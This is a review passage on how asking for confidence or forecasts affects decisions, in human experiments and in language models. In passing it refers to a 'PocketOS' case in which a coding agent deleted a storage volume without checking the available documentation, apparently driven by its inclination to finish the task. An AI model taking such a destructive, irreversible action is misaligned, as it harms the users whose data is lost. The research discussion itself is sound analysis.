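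### More careful or more distracted

*Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a much simpler task. In one experiment, 28 people judged whether orange or blue filled more of a rectangle, and in another, 28 people judged which of two circles held more dots. Each person made 400 judgments and earned a little money for every correct one. After each of 200 judgments, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After each of the other 200, they pressed whichever of those numbers the computer highlighted, so both conditions involved an extra key press.

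Expecting to rate their confidence made people slower and slightly more accurate. In the first experiment, the typical judgment took 1.74 seconds instead of 1.52, and accuracy rose from 79% to 82%. In the second, it took 1.06 seconds instead of 0.94, and accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. The slowing is well supported by these and earlier experiments, but the evidence for better accuracy is weaker, and some earlier experiments found no improvement.

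To find out why people slowed down, Li and colleagues fitted a *drift-diffusion model* to the answers and response times. The model treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence, which ends when the tally reaches one of two boundaries, here "orange" or "blue". Two of its quantities matter most:

- The *drift rate* is how fast the tally moves, on average, towards the correct boundary. It is higher when a person extracts better information from the picture.
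- The *boundary separation* is how much evidence a person requires before answering. Raising it makes answers slower and more accurate.

In both experiments, people who expected to rate their confidence waited for more evidence before choosing (a larger boundary separation), but there was no detectable effect on how well they read that evidence (the drift rate). Telling them to take their time might have worked equally well.

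Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, found the opposite effect when people had to choose and rate their confidence at the same time. Students saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds, one with 45 dots and one with 55, and said which had more. In some blocks they had two buttons, "left" and "right". In others they had four: "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". They had no time limit for answering.

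In the first experiment, 40 students were 78% accurate when they chose left or right with two buttons, and 75% accurate with four buttons that combined the choice with a confidence rating. The second experiment, with another 40 students, added a condition in which students chose first and then rated their confidence. Accuracy was 79.2% without a rating, 79.8% with the rating afterwards and 71.3% with the combined buttons.

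Double and Birney ran a third experiment to check whether four buttons were simply harder to use than two. Half of the 80 students saw a blank screen for 4.5 seconds before the buttons appeared, long enough to make up their minds. Those students did as well with four buttons as with two, while the others again did worse with four. Judging confidence while still deciding therefore seems to cause the harm. The researchers suspect that when people judge their confidence, they draw on extra information that doesn't help them judge the dots, such as how well they have been doing so far.

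A rating given afterwards improved accuracy for Li and colleagues but not here. This may be because Li and colleagues left each picture on the screen until the person answered, so a more cautious person could keep looking. In the 2024 experiments, the dots had already disappeared, so a more cautious person could not look for longer. Similarly, Engelmann and colleagues' bonuses for accuracy helped only where extra effort could bring in more information. Double and Birney wonder whether the effect was muted because their participants gave ratings in only some blocks, but this seems less likely because Li and colleagues' participants also alternated between rating and not rating.

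A coding agent that can still open the documentation is like a person who can still see the picture. If it has to give its action and its confidence in a single field, it is closer to the students with four buttons. Asking for the two separately takes little extra effort, though language models may not suffer from the same interference.

### Forecasting an opponent's move

In economists' experiments, people forecast someone else's behavior instead of their own success. The table shows the payoffs from one of these experiments, a prisoner's dilemma used by Croson. Each cell gives player A's payoff, then player B's.

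| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 75, 75 | 25, 85 |
| **A defects** | 85, 25 | 30, 30 |

A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given a forecast of what the opponent will do. An action is *dominated* if another action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Cooperating is dominated here because defecting gets A 85 instead of 75 if B cooperates, and 30 instead of 25 if B defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to every possible forecast, so a player who cares only about their own payoff doesn't need a forecast.

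Asking players for a forecast changed how they played, even though their best response didn't depend on it. Hoffmann (2016), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, recounts that Croson's players defected more often when asked what they expected the other player to do, and contributed less in a second game about paying into a shared fund. Both changes brought play closer to the game-theoretic prediction. The question must have changed how players thought about the game, perhaps by making them look at it from the other player's side.

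Whether play improved depends on whether it is judged by each player's own payoff or by the pair's total. Each player gains by defecting, but if both defect, they get 30 each instead of the 75 each they would get by cooperating. Results also differed in other experiments, which used shared funds. Gächter and Renner found that asking for forecasts increased contributions, and Wilcox and Feltovich found no effect.

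Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, suspected that these contradictions might depend on the game and on how researchers asked for forecasts. They used a game in which the forecast does matter. One player chooses up or down, the other chooses left or right, and each point is worth 20 cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

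Suppose the row player, who chooses between up and down, thinks the opponent will play left with probability p. Up then has an expected payoff of 19p, and down has an expected payoff of 1 − p. Up is better when 19p > 1 − p, or when p is above 5%. The decision to delete a volume has a similar threshold, but here the large payoff makes the tempting action right even when success is unlikely.

Each pair played 36 rounds. Forty pairs were not asked for a forecast. In 46 pairs, both players guessed the opponent's next move before each round, with no reward for being right. In another 46 pairs, both players instead stated a probability and could earn up to 10 cents a round under the quadratic scoring rule.

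Only the scoring rule changed play, and only among the row players, who had the lopsided payoffs. In the first 12 rounds, they chose up at a different rate from the row players who were asked nothing, but the difference had disappeared by the last 12 rounds. The simple comparison is close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.04 or 0.055, depending on the test), but a statistical model of how the players learned gave stronger evidence that the groups differed. The unpaid guess had no detectable effect, although Croson found one using the same kind of guess.

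Rutström and Wilcox also used the moves to estimate what row players believed at the start. Players who weren't asked for a forecast seem to have put the probability that their opponent would play left at 89%. For players asked under the scoring rule, the estimate was 45%. Opponents actually opened with left 40% of the time in the first group and 35% in the second. Having to state a probability, and being paid for accuracy, seems to have given players a realistic forecast from the start. Players who weren't asked needed about twenty rounds to match it.

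But 89% and 45% are both far above the 5% threshold, so in a single round, up is the best move under either forecast. Over 36 rounds with the same opponent, the choice is harder because a player who keeps choosing up teaches the other to choose right. The row players' moves suggest that they took this into account. Still, asking for a probability here probably improved the belief a good deal without clearly improving the decision.

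Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that asking for a forecast affects choices when a player's automatic inclination conflicts with careful thought. The 19 points tempt a player to choose up, and in Croson's game the fair, generous outcome tempts players to cooperate. Nyarko and Schotter found no effect in a game with similar payoffs in every cell and little to tempt players. The conjecture fits the hope that asking an agent for a probability will counteract its inclination to finish its task, but it comes from comparing a handful of games whose results were already known.

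Hoffmann tested the role of the game more directly, with 122 people and 20 different games. One group chose a move and stated a forecast on the same screen. The other group chose moves in all 20 games before learning that they would also be asked for a forecast in each. Nobody saw any outcomes until the end. For any one game, Hoffmann paid for either the move or the forecast, but not both. Otherwise, a player could cooperate and forecast that the opponent would defect, without believing it, just to collect something if the opponent did defect.

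In games that players can solve by repeatedly crossing out dominated actions, asking for a forecast raised the share of moves that fitted the theoretical solution from 60.8% to 68.4%. One major reason was that people chose fewer dominated actions. Avoiding those doesn't require a forecast of the opponent, so the question seems to have made people study the payoffs harder. In games with an alternative outcome that paid both players equally, fewer moves fitted the solution when people were asked for a forecast, and there was no general effect across all the games.

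### How often people follow their own forecasts

An AI agent may state a probability and then ignore it, as people often do. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 games with three possible moves each and also forecast their opponents' moves. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own forecast in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when forecasting than when playing.

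In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli collected figures from earlier experiments on how often people chose the best response to their stated forecast. The table groups those figures by the number of moves available and adds Wolff and Folli's own figure, 68% with four moves.

| Possible moves | Best responses to own forecast | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 57% to 89% | 50% |
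| Three | 52% to 69% | 33% |
| Four | 56% to 68% | 25% |

Even the lowest rates are better than chance, so people's forecasts are somewhat related to their choices. But in most of these experiments, people acted against their own forecast at least a quarter of the time, even with money at stake.

In Wolff and Folli's experiment, 55 people chose one of four boxes 24 times, and won €7 if an earlier participant had picked a different box. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 earlier choices. Wolff and Folli expected people with more information to follow their own forecasts more closely, but those people did not. The researchers looked for an explanation afterwards.

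Wolff and Folli propose that people's actions can differ from their stated forecasts because people do not hold a single probability for an event. In their example, someone offered a bet on a football match thinks during the conversation that the team has a 60% chance. On the way home, the person remembers that a top scorer is injured and lowers the estimate to about 33%, despite receiving no new information. In this *belief-sampling model*, people draw an estimate from a range each time they need one, so the forecast they write down and the action they take come from different draws. More information does not necessarily help, because evidence that contradicts a person's first impression can leave them less certain.

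Wolff and Folli tested this in a further experiment by asking people for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, with nothing new on the screen. Their two answers often differed, and the model predicted when they would.

Random variation in a person's estimates can be enough to create an action-belief gap. Suppose a person's average estimate makes one action right, and 90% of their momentary estimates favor that action. If their stated probability and their action come from independent draws of these estimates, the two agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The person acts against their stated probability the other 18% of the time, with no goal or wish involved. Forcing the action to follow the stated probability would close the gap but wouldn't improve the action, because the stated probability is just as likely to come from the 10% of estimates that favor the wrong action.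 Averaging several estimates would help more. A gap in an AI agent's decisions could have the same cause, and a developer can check for this by asking for the probability several times.

### Asking after the choice

Asking people for a forecast after they have chosen cannot affect their choice, and their answer may be influenced by what they chose. Hoffmann's two groups gave similar forecasts on average, whether they stated them along with their moves or afterwards, but the moves matched the forecasts more often when people gave both together. Hoffmann's explanation is that being asked makes people reconsider what the opponent will do, and only people who have not yet committed to a move can act on that. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players also chose the best response to their forecasts more often when they forecast first (59% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise), although the order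 had no detectable effect on which moves they made.

People who give a forecast and a move together could also be adjusting the forecast to suit the move. The similar averages in Hoffmann's two groups are only weak evidence against this, because adjustments in opposite directions would cancel out.

Bauer and Wolff (2018) looked for such adjustments and found that they depend on how researchers ask for the forecast. With one way of asking, people assumed that others would choose as they had. When people thought about the particular opponent they were facing, they instead made forecasts that justified the move they had already made. Bauer and Wolff also consider wishful thinking, which would lead people to forecast whatever pays them most.

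Projection and rationalization lead to opposite forecasts in the box game. Someone who has picked the second box wins if the other player picked a different one. Projection leads them to expect that the other player also picked the second box, which makes their own choice look like a mistake. Rationalization leads them to expect a different pick, which makes their choice look clever. Wishful thinking leads to the same forecast as rationalization in this game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. There, a hopeful player who has cooperated will expect the other to cooperate. A player looking to justify cooperating by its payoff has no forecast that would help, because cooperating is never the best response.

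Once Bauer and Wolff corrected for these biases statistically, how people were asked no longer made a difference. Without the correction, people's forecasts make them look more strategic than they are. The best-response rates in the table may therefore be too high wherever people chose before forecasting, as they did in Wolff and Folli's own experiment. For the same reason, if an agent's log shows that its stated probabilities always agree with its actions, that is weak evidence that the probabilities guided the actions. A language model that can read its earlier choice while writing the probability can make the probability fit the choice.

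Bauer and Wolff suspect that no way of asking is entirely neutral. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that the format of the question sets an uninformative default that shifts the probabilities people report, even when well-designed incentives reward accuracy. This happened in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official surveys of expected inflation. If a rule permits an action only above a certain stated probability, such a shift could change whether the action is permitted.

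Hua (2025), in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, registered a trial that tests whether asking first reduces self-serving behavior, which none of these experiments does. In one task, people make a choice that affects someone else's payoff and can choose whether to find out what that payoff is. Many people in such experiments prefer not to know, which lets them take the option that suits them with less guilt. Some participants estimate how many others looked at the payoffs and then decide whether to look themselves, while some give the estimate afterwards. A second task makes the same comparison for lying about a die roll. The people asked afterwards choose without having seen the question, so the comparison isolates the effect of being asked first.

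The first task is closer to the PocketOS case than guessing boxes or counting dots, because an agent that deletes a volume without reading the available documentation resembles a participant who leaves the payoffs covered. Hua planned for at least 170 people in each of the two main groups, enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in how many avoid the information. An earlier study, Hua (2025), *I Didn't Know Either*, also had people predict how often others looked, but then told them the answer, so it could not separate the effect of predicting from the effect of learning the answer. The newer trial finished collecting data in August 2025, and its registry entry lists no results. Hua predicted that forecasting others' actions would reduce this kind of evasion, and the title of the analysis plan words that prediction as a finding.

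## What a language model's stated confidence measures

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is, read the probabilities it computes as it writes, or ask it the same question several times and see how often the answer stays the same. These methods often give different figures for the same answer, and some predict better than others whether the answer is right.

### Three ways to get a figure

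Suppose a model answers "Cambridge" when asked where Charles Babbage was born. The simplest way to measure its confidence is to have it state the probability that this answer is correct. Researchers call this probability *verbalized confidence*. The method works with any model, including commercial ones that show users only text.

Another method uses *token probabilities*. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model would write exactly that answer. If it gives "Cam" a probability of 0.8 and then "bridge" a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.72. Longer answers get smaller products, so some researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85. Both figures apply to one particular wording,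 so "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing.

*Sample agreement* avoids that problem. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counts how often each answer appears. If seven answers are London and three are Cambridge, London gets 70%. *Semantic entropy* is a related measure that groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.3 if all ten differ.

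A model's token probability for an answer, how often it repeats that answer, and its stated confidence can each differ from the chance that the answer is right. If a model has learned something false, it can give the false answer a high token probability, repeat it ten times out of ten, and state 95% confidence in it.

### Why the early findings conflict

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could sometimes judge whether their own answers were correct, and Lin and colleagues trained a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Researchers then disagreed about how best to measure a model's confidence, a dispute that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) summarizes. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities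 were better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was better than stated confidence.

Kim and Kang show that the way researchers measure token probabilities can determine the result. They took answers from five small, openly available models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the question alone and 0.732 when it followed the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability.

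The change also affected how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC of token probabilities was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both comparisons, so whether it did better or worse than token probabilities depended on the prompt used to measure them, even though the answers were the same. A developer who sets a cutoff for token probabilities using one prompt can't rely on it with another.

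Results from newer models also favour stated confidence over sample agreement, the opposite of what Xiong and colleagues found. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further answers. All three further answers repeated the mistake for two of Sonnet's eight wrong answers and four of DeepSeek's nine. The exact figures are uncertain because the models made so few mistakes, but the repeated mistakes show why agreement among a model's answers can be weak evidence that they are correct.

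Meyer and colleagues also rechecked by hand every answer that automatic marking had counted as wrong, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. When a confident right answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident, so some of the overconfidence reported in this literature may come from errors in answer keys.

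### Small changes to the question

Double and Birney found hints in experiments with people that "confident" and "likely" might have different effects. The wording of the question matters for language models too. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and either reworded the question about it or asked for the probability that it was wrong and subtracted that from 100%. Scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The score crossed 80% for between 4% and 9% of answers, so the phrasing alone would have changed whether an agent could proceed on those answers under a rule that required a score above 80%.

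Larger models' stated confidence seems to vary less with the wording and scale of the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found this by comparing requests for a "probability", a "confidence" and a "certainty", and scales running to 1, 10 or 100%.

How well stated confidence tracks correctness also depends on which answer the model is rating. Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. A correct answer got just 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it got less. A correct answer in its most standard form got 11.4 points more than an equally correct alternative name. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the true one. Having one agent check another's claims by stating a probability therefore needs separate testing, because good results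 from models rating their own answers don't carry over. These were small models, though, and newer ones may do better.

### Reasoning first

A language model seems to form its stated confidence by evaluating how well its answer fits the question after it has written the answer. If stated confidence simply reported token probabilities, it should depend on the model's internal activity just before the answer, which produces the first token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that this activity has no causal effect on the stated number. A linear formula applied to this activity accounted for about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% for the activity just after the answer.

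In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) argue that a model needs to do more than that. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end early. The table compares no reasoning, about 200 tokens of reasoning, and semantic entropy calculated from ten short answers that together used a similar number of tokens.

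| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated, no reasoning | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated, 200 tokens of reasoning | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated, 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
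| Mathematical | Stated, 200 tokens of reasoning | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 25% | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance. With the longest reasoning, about 3,500 tokens, it reached 0.88 and matched semantic entropy. On factual questions, reasoning hardly improved the answers, since the model could either recall the fact or not, but it made the stated confidence much more informative. Podolak and Verma think the reasoning works like sampling, in that it brings up alternatives such as London and the final number summarizes how much weight the reasoning gave them.

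To test whether DeepSeek's stated confidence comes from its written reasoning, researchers gave its longest reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to estimate which answer DeepSeek would choose. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's mistakes almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851 respectively. They conclude that the written reasoning contains nearly all the information behind the stated confidence, and that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of certainty that it could report without reasoning.

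The evidence doesn't quite support that. The reader's scores were as useful as DeepSeek's but often different, with a rank correlation of only 0.57 between them. DeepSeek also had instructions to keep reevaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in the published example it calls itself "pretty confident". A reader can use remarks like that without inferring anything from the alternatives.

Other work suggests that models have information about their accuracy that they don't express in text. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple formulas to predict correctness from models' internal activity, and the best formulas did so better than the models' stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues also got AUROCs above 0.93 from confidence that models stated alongside short answers, although the models may have reasoned before replying. A safer conclusion is that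 reasoning makes stated confidence much more useful in some models, including on questions where reasoning doesn't improve the answer. If a developer prompts an agent for a probability without leaving it room to reason first, the number may mean very little.

### Asking for a probability for every answer

Reasoning may help by bringing up alternative answers, so a prompt could ask for them directly. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) had models divide 100% among all the possible answers, with a "none of the above" option for open-ended questions. Under this constraint, a model that gives 40% to one diagnosis can give at most 60% to another.

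*Expected calibration error* measures calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If answers given 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group's gap is 0.2. On MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam, GPT-4.1 answered 42% of questions correctly when asked for a single confidence figure. Its calibration error was 0.56, so its stated confidence must have averaged close to 98%. Asking for a full probability distribution cut the error to 0.29 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.66. On an easier medical exam, where GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, asking for the distribution made its calibration slightly worse.

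Wang, Ma and Liu found that the distribution prompt made one small model write about 50% more tokens, so the extra reasoning alone may explain the improvement. A longer prompt with more detailed guidance about confidence did not produce the same improvement, which is some evidence that listing the alternatives matters. However, they did not compare prompts that led to equal amounts of reasoning.

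### Asking for several estimates

Since averaging two of their own estimates helps people, it is tempting to have a model do the same within a single reply. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives an example of what this looks like. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to look for birds. It then had to judge how likely it was that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it said 2%. Asked in a separate conversation for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was, it gave:

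- 0.5%, with a weight of 0.15
- 1%, with a weight of 0.30
- 2%, with a weight of 0.30
- 3%, with a weight of 0.15
- 5%, with a weight of 0.10

Multiplying each estimate by its weight and adding the results gives 0.075 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.925%. This is almost the same number as in the shorter reply, although the longer reply looks more careful.

One example can't show whether the method helps in general, and nobody knows the true probability for Tomasz. Jhang therefore tested four other models on problems with exact answers. Some problems required Bayes' rule. For instance, if 1% of parts are faulty, and a test flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, then a flagged part has an 8.3% chance of being faulty. Other problems described the same facts in terms of either success or failure and asked for the chance of success, which should not depend on the description. The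 table shows the average errors in percentage points. The last column is the gap between a model's answers to the two descriptions.

| What the prompt asked for | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, success or failure | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate, after working it out | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

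Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. For the replies that contained weights, Jhang averaged the estimates with and without using the weights, and the results differed by less than 0.1 points. The problem must therefore have been that the request for weights changed the estimates the models wrote. Jhang did not test why the request had this effect.

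Asking for several weighted estimates instead of one increased the error by 5.46 points on Bayes' rule problems and reduced it by 5.76 points on success-or-failure problems. Nearly all of that reduction came from one model, Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The error of the other three models rose by an average of 2.8 points. Working the problem out first was more accurate than every other method, which makes sense for problems that have a correct calculation. A coding agent estimating what a storage volume contains has no such calculation, so the size of that benefit won't carry over.

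More capable models did not respond consistently either. In one of Jhang's earlier tests, models learned that something had happened and then had to say how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for several weighted estimates increased the error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2. Estimates near 100% can only spread downwards, which lowers their average, and this may explain gpt-oss-120b's increased error. The effect would matter for an agent that needs 99.9% confidence before deleting something, because a few lower estimates would block the deletion however strong the evidence was.

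Jhang also tested a version of the distribution prompt on questions with three possible answers. Models' errors were 1.27 points smaller when they gave the three probabilities freely and a program scaled them to add up to 100% than when the prompt required them to add up. Scaling by program did not clearly make the answer with the highest probability more likely to be correct. A developer who wants a distribution over the alternatives may still do better to have code scale the probabilities.

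### Before or after the answer

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between confidence stated before and after a model answers. The first should be the chance that the model will solve the question, and the second should be the chance that the particular answer it gave is right. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the best estimate beforehand is 60% every time. Afterwards, a model that could recognize its mistakes perfectly would say 100% for the six in ten answers that were right and 0% for the other four. The average would still be 60%, but the later estimates would separate right answers from wrong ones.

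*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares confidence stated before and after answering, with 1,800 samples in each subject area. Confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly every case. The improvement was mostly modest and was largest in mathematics, where a written solution gives the model something to check. Stated confidence also seems to be driven by the model's evaluation of its answer, which it can't make until it has answered.

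Asking a model for its confidence doesn't seem to change its accuracy much. Wang, Ma and Liu report four models' accuracy on five sets of questions, with and without a request for a confidence figure. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 20 comparisons, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 1. The changes ranged from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 3.9, and several of the tests had 1,000 questions or fewer, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. In the reasoning tests on people, confidence ratings helped some groups and harmed others, and the effect could also vary between models even though the average change is near zero. DeepSeek-V3 improved slightly on all five sets, while the smallest model got worse on four of them.

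Training a model to state better probabilities has little effect on the accuracy of its answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence from 4.99 to 0.50 in the small model Llama-3-8B, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. Wang, Ma and Liu rewarded another small model with one point for a right answer, minus a quadratic penalty for misplaced confidence. On three multiple-choice tests, its accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a model rewarded only for right answers.

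### Forecasting the world

Language models have become very good at estimating the probability of events they don't influence. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots forecast questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. On yes-or-no questions, it compares the median forecast of the ten best bots with the median forecast of ten professional forecasters. A score of 0 means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their most recent score, −0.26, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

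The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion by comparing models with a different group of elite human forecasters on a different set of questions.

These results come from whole systems that do much more than prompt a model for a probability. The winning bot of spring 2026 ran several searches for news and other research on each question, then combined a number of forecasts. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which all use the same prompt. In these bots, the model receives a summary of the news and has to describe what would happen if nothing changed, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen before giving a probability. None of these simpler bots finished in the spring top ten. Combining more forecasts doesn't always help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08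 in the summer.

Models are much worse at forecasting their own success than at forecasting outside events, and coding agents especially tend to overestimate how well they will do. A bot forecasting Tesla's deliveries can look up past deliveries and recent news, but a model judging its own answer often has to rely on the same knowledge that produced the answer. An error in that knowledge can therefore cause both the wrong answer and the model's confidence in it.

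The coding agent at PocketOS faced a question that was closer to a Metaculus question than to a forecast of its own success. But unlike the Metaculus bots, the agent had a stake in whether the answer was yes or no.

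## Models that state a belief and then decide

A calibrated probability improves an agent's decisions only if the agent uses it when choosing. Sun and colleagues, who first split regret into belief loss and an optimization residual, came closest to testing this directly. They gave language models decisions with stated costs, asked for both a probability and a choice, and varied whether the model could see its own probability when it chose. They then trained small models in four ways to test whether better probabilities lead to better choices.

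### Decisions with a known right answer

Sun and colleagues built three tasks in which they could compute the true probability for every case. In the first, a language model reads a synthetic table of 300 past observations, each with five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and estimates the chance of the outcome for a new case. The second uses HailFinder, a statistical model of severe weather published in 1996. Sun and colleagues turned seven of its 56 variables into short descriptions of the weather around Denver. The language model reads a description, estimates the chance of significant or severe hail, and decides whether to issue a warning. In the third, the language model reads notes about simulated patients with symptoms such as breathlessness or a high fever. It estimates the chance of pneumonia or a common cold and decides whether to send the patient for further evaluation.

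Every task used the same nine cost settings. The cost of acting wrongly rose from 1 to 9 in whole-number steps, and the two costs always added up to 10, so the decision threshold ranged from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. A model that only became more cautious would gain in some settings and lose in others. Sun and colleagues divide each regret by the larger of the two costs, which puts total regret on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, where acting wrongly cost 8 and holding wrongly cost 2, the regret of 2.0 becomes 0.25.

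The models had no task to finish and no reason to prefer either action apart from the costs. The experiments therefore test whether a model can use a probability to choose an action, not whether stating one keeps a goal from biasing its judgment.

### Keeping the probability in view

Sun and colleagues compared two formats using Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. In one, the model gave its probability and made its choice in separate conversations. In the other, it gave its probability first, then saw the costs and chose in the same conversation.

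Before any training, keeping the stated probability in view lowered Qwen's total regret on all three tasks. Belief loss stayed the same because both formats asked for the probability in the same way, so all of the improvement came from the optimization residual. For hail and clinical notes, the residual shrank considerably but stayed above zero. For the tables it became negative, so the model's choices sometimes made up for errors in its stated probabilities.

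In separate conversations, the untrained model's choices often conflicted with its stated probabilities. On the tables and the notes, the most effective training later raised the share of choices that fitted the stated probability by 17 to 18 percentage points, so at least that share must have conflicted before training.

The improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from stating a probability. Qwen could reason briefly before giving its probability and again before choosing, with its earlier reasoning still in the conversation. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a model that reasoned twice about the same evidence without writing a probability would improve as much.

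A smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helps a little by adding a condition in which the model received its earlier probability and the costs, but none of the evidence.

| Reasoning | What the model had when choosing | Choices that fit the probability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evidence | 87.0% | 0.018 |
| None | Evidence and probability | 89.9% | 0.023 |
| None | Probability | 87.7% | 0.022 |
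| Medium | Evidence | 98.4% | 0.0043 |
| Medium | Evidence and probability | 99.8% | 0.0003 |
| Medium | Probability | 100% | 0.0003 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 did as well when given only the probability as when given the whole earlier conversation. The probability was therefore enough for a good choice, although more reasoning without one might have been too. The small gap that remained in separate conversations probably arose because the model acted on a slightly different estimate from the one it reported.

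With reasoning off, keeping the probability in view brought slightly more choices into line with it but did not reduce the residual. Even when GPT-5.5 only had to compare a probability with two costs, about one in eight of its choices was wrong given that probability. Sun and colleagues think it had trouble working out which action had the lower expected cost, though they can't rule out that it didn't fully accept the probability it received. Either way, a developer who asks an agent for a probability should also let it reason about the costs, or have code make the comparison.

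### What goes wrong in stronger models

Sun and colleagues also tested leading models on tables with zero, one, three or five features, using separate conversations. With no features or one, the model only has to find how often the outcome occurred in the relevant rows. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning, had zero regret at every threshold on these tables. With three features, all four had a total regret of 0.005, essentially all of it belief loss. The next table shows the results with five features, where the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

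| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Turning off GPT-5.5's reasoning hardly changed its belief loss but made its residual about four times as large. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest total regret of the models tested, even though its stated probabilities were worse than those of most other models. Forcing it to follow those probabilities would have raised its regret from 0.016 to 0.026.

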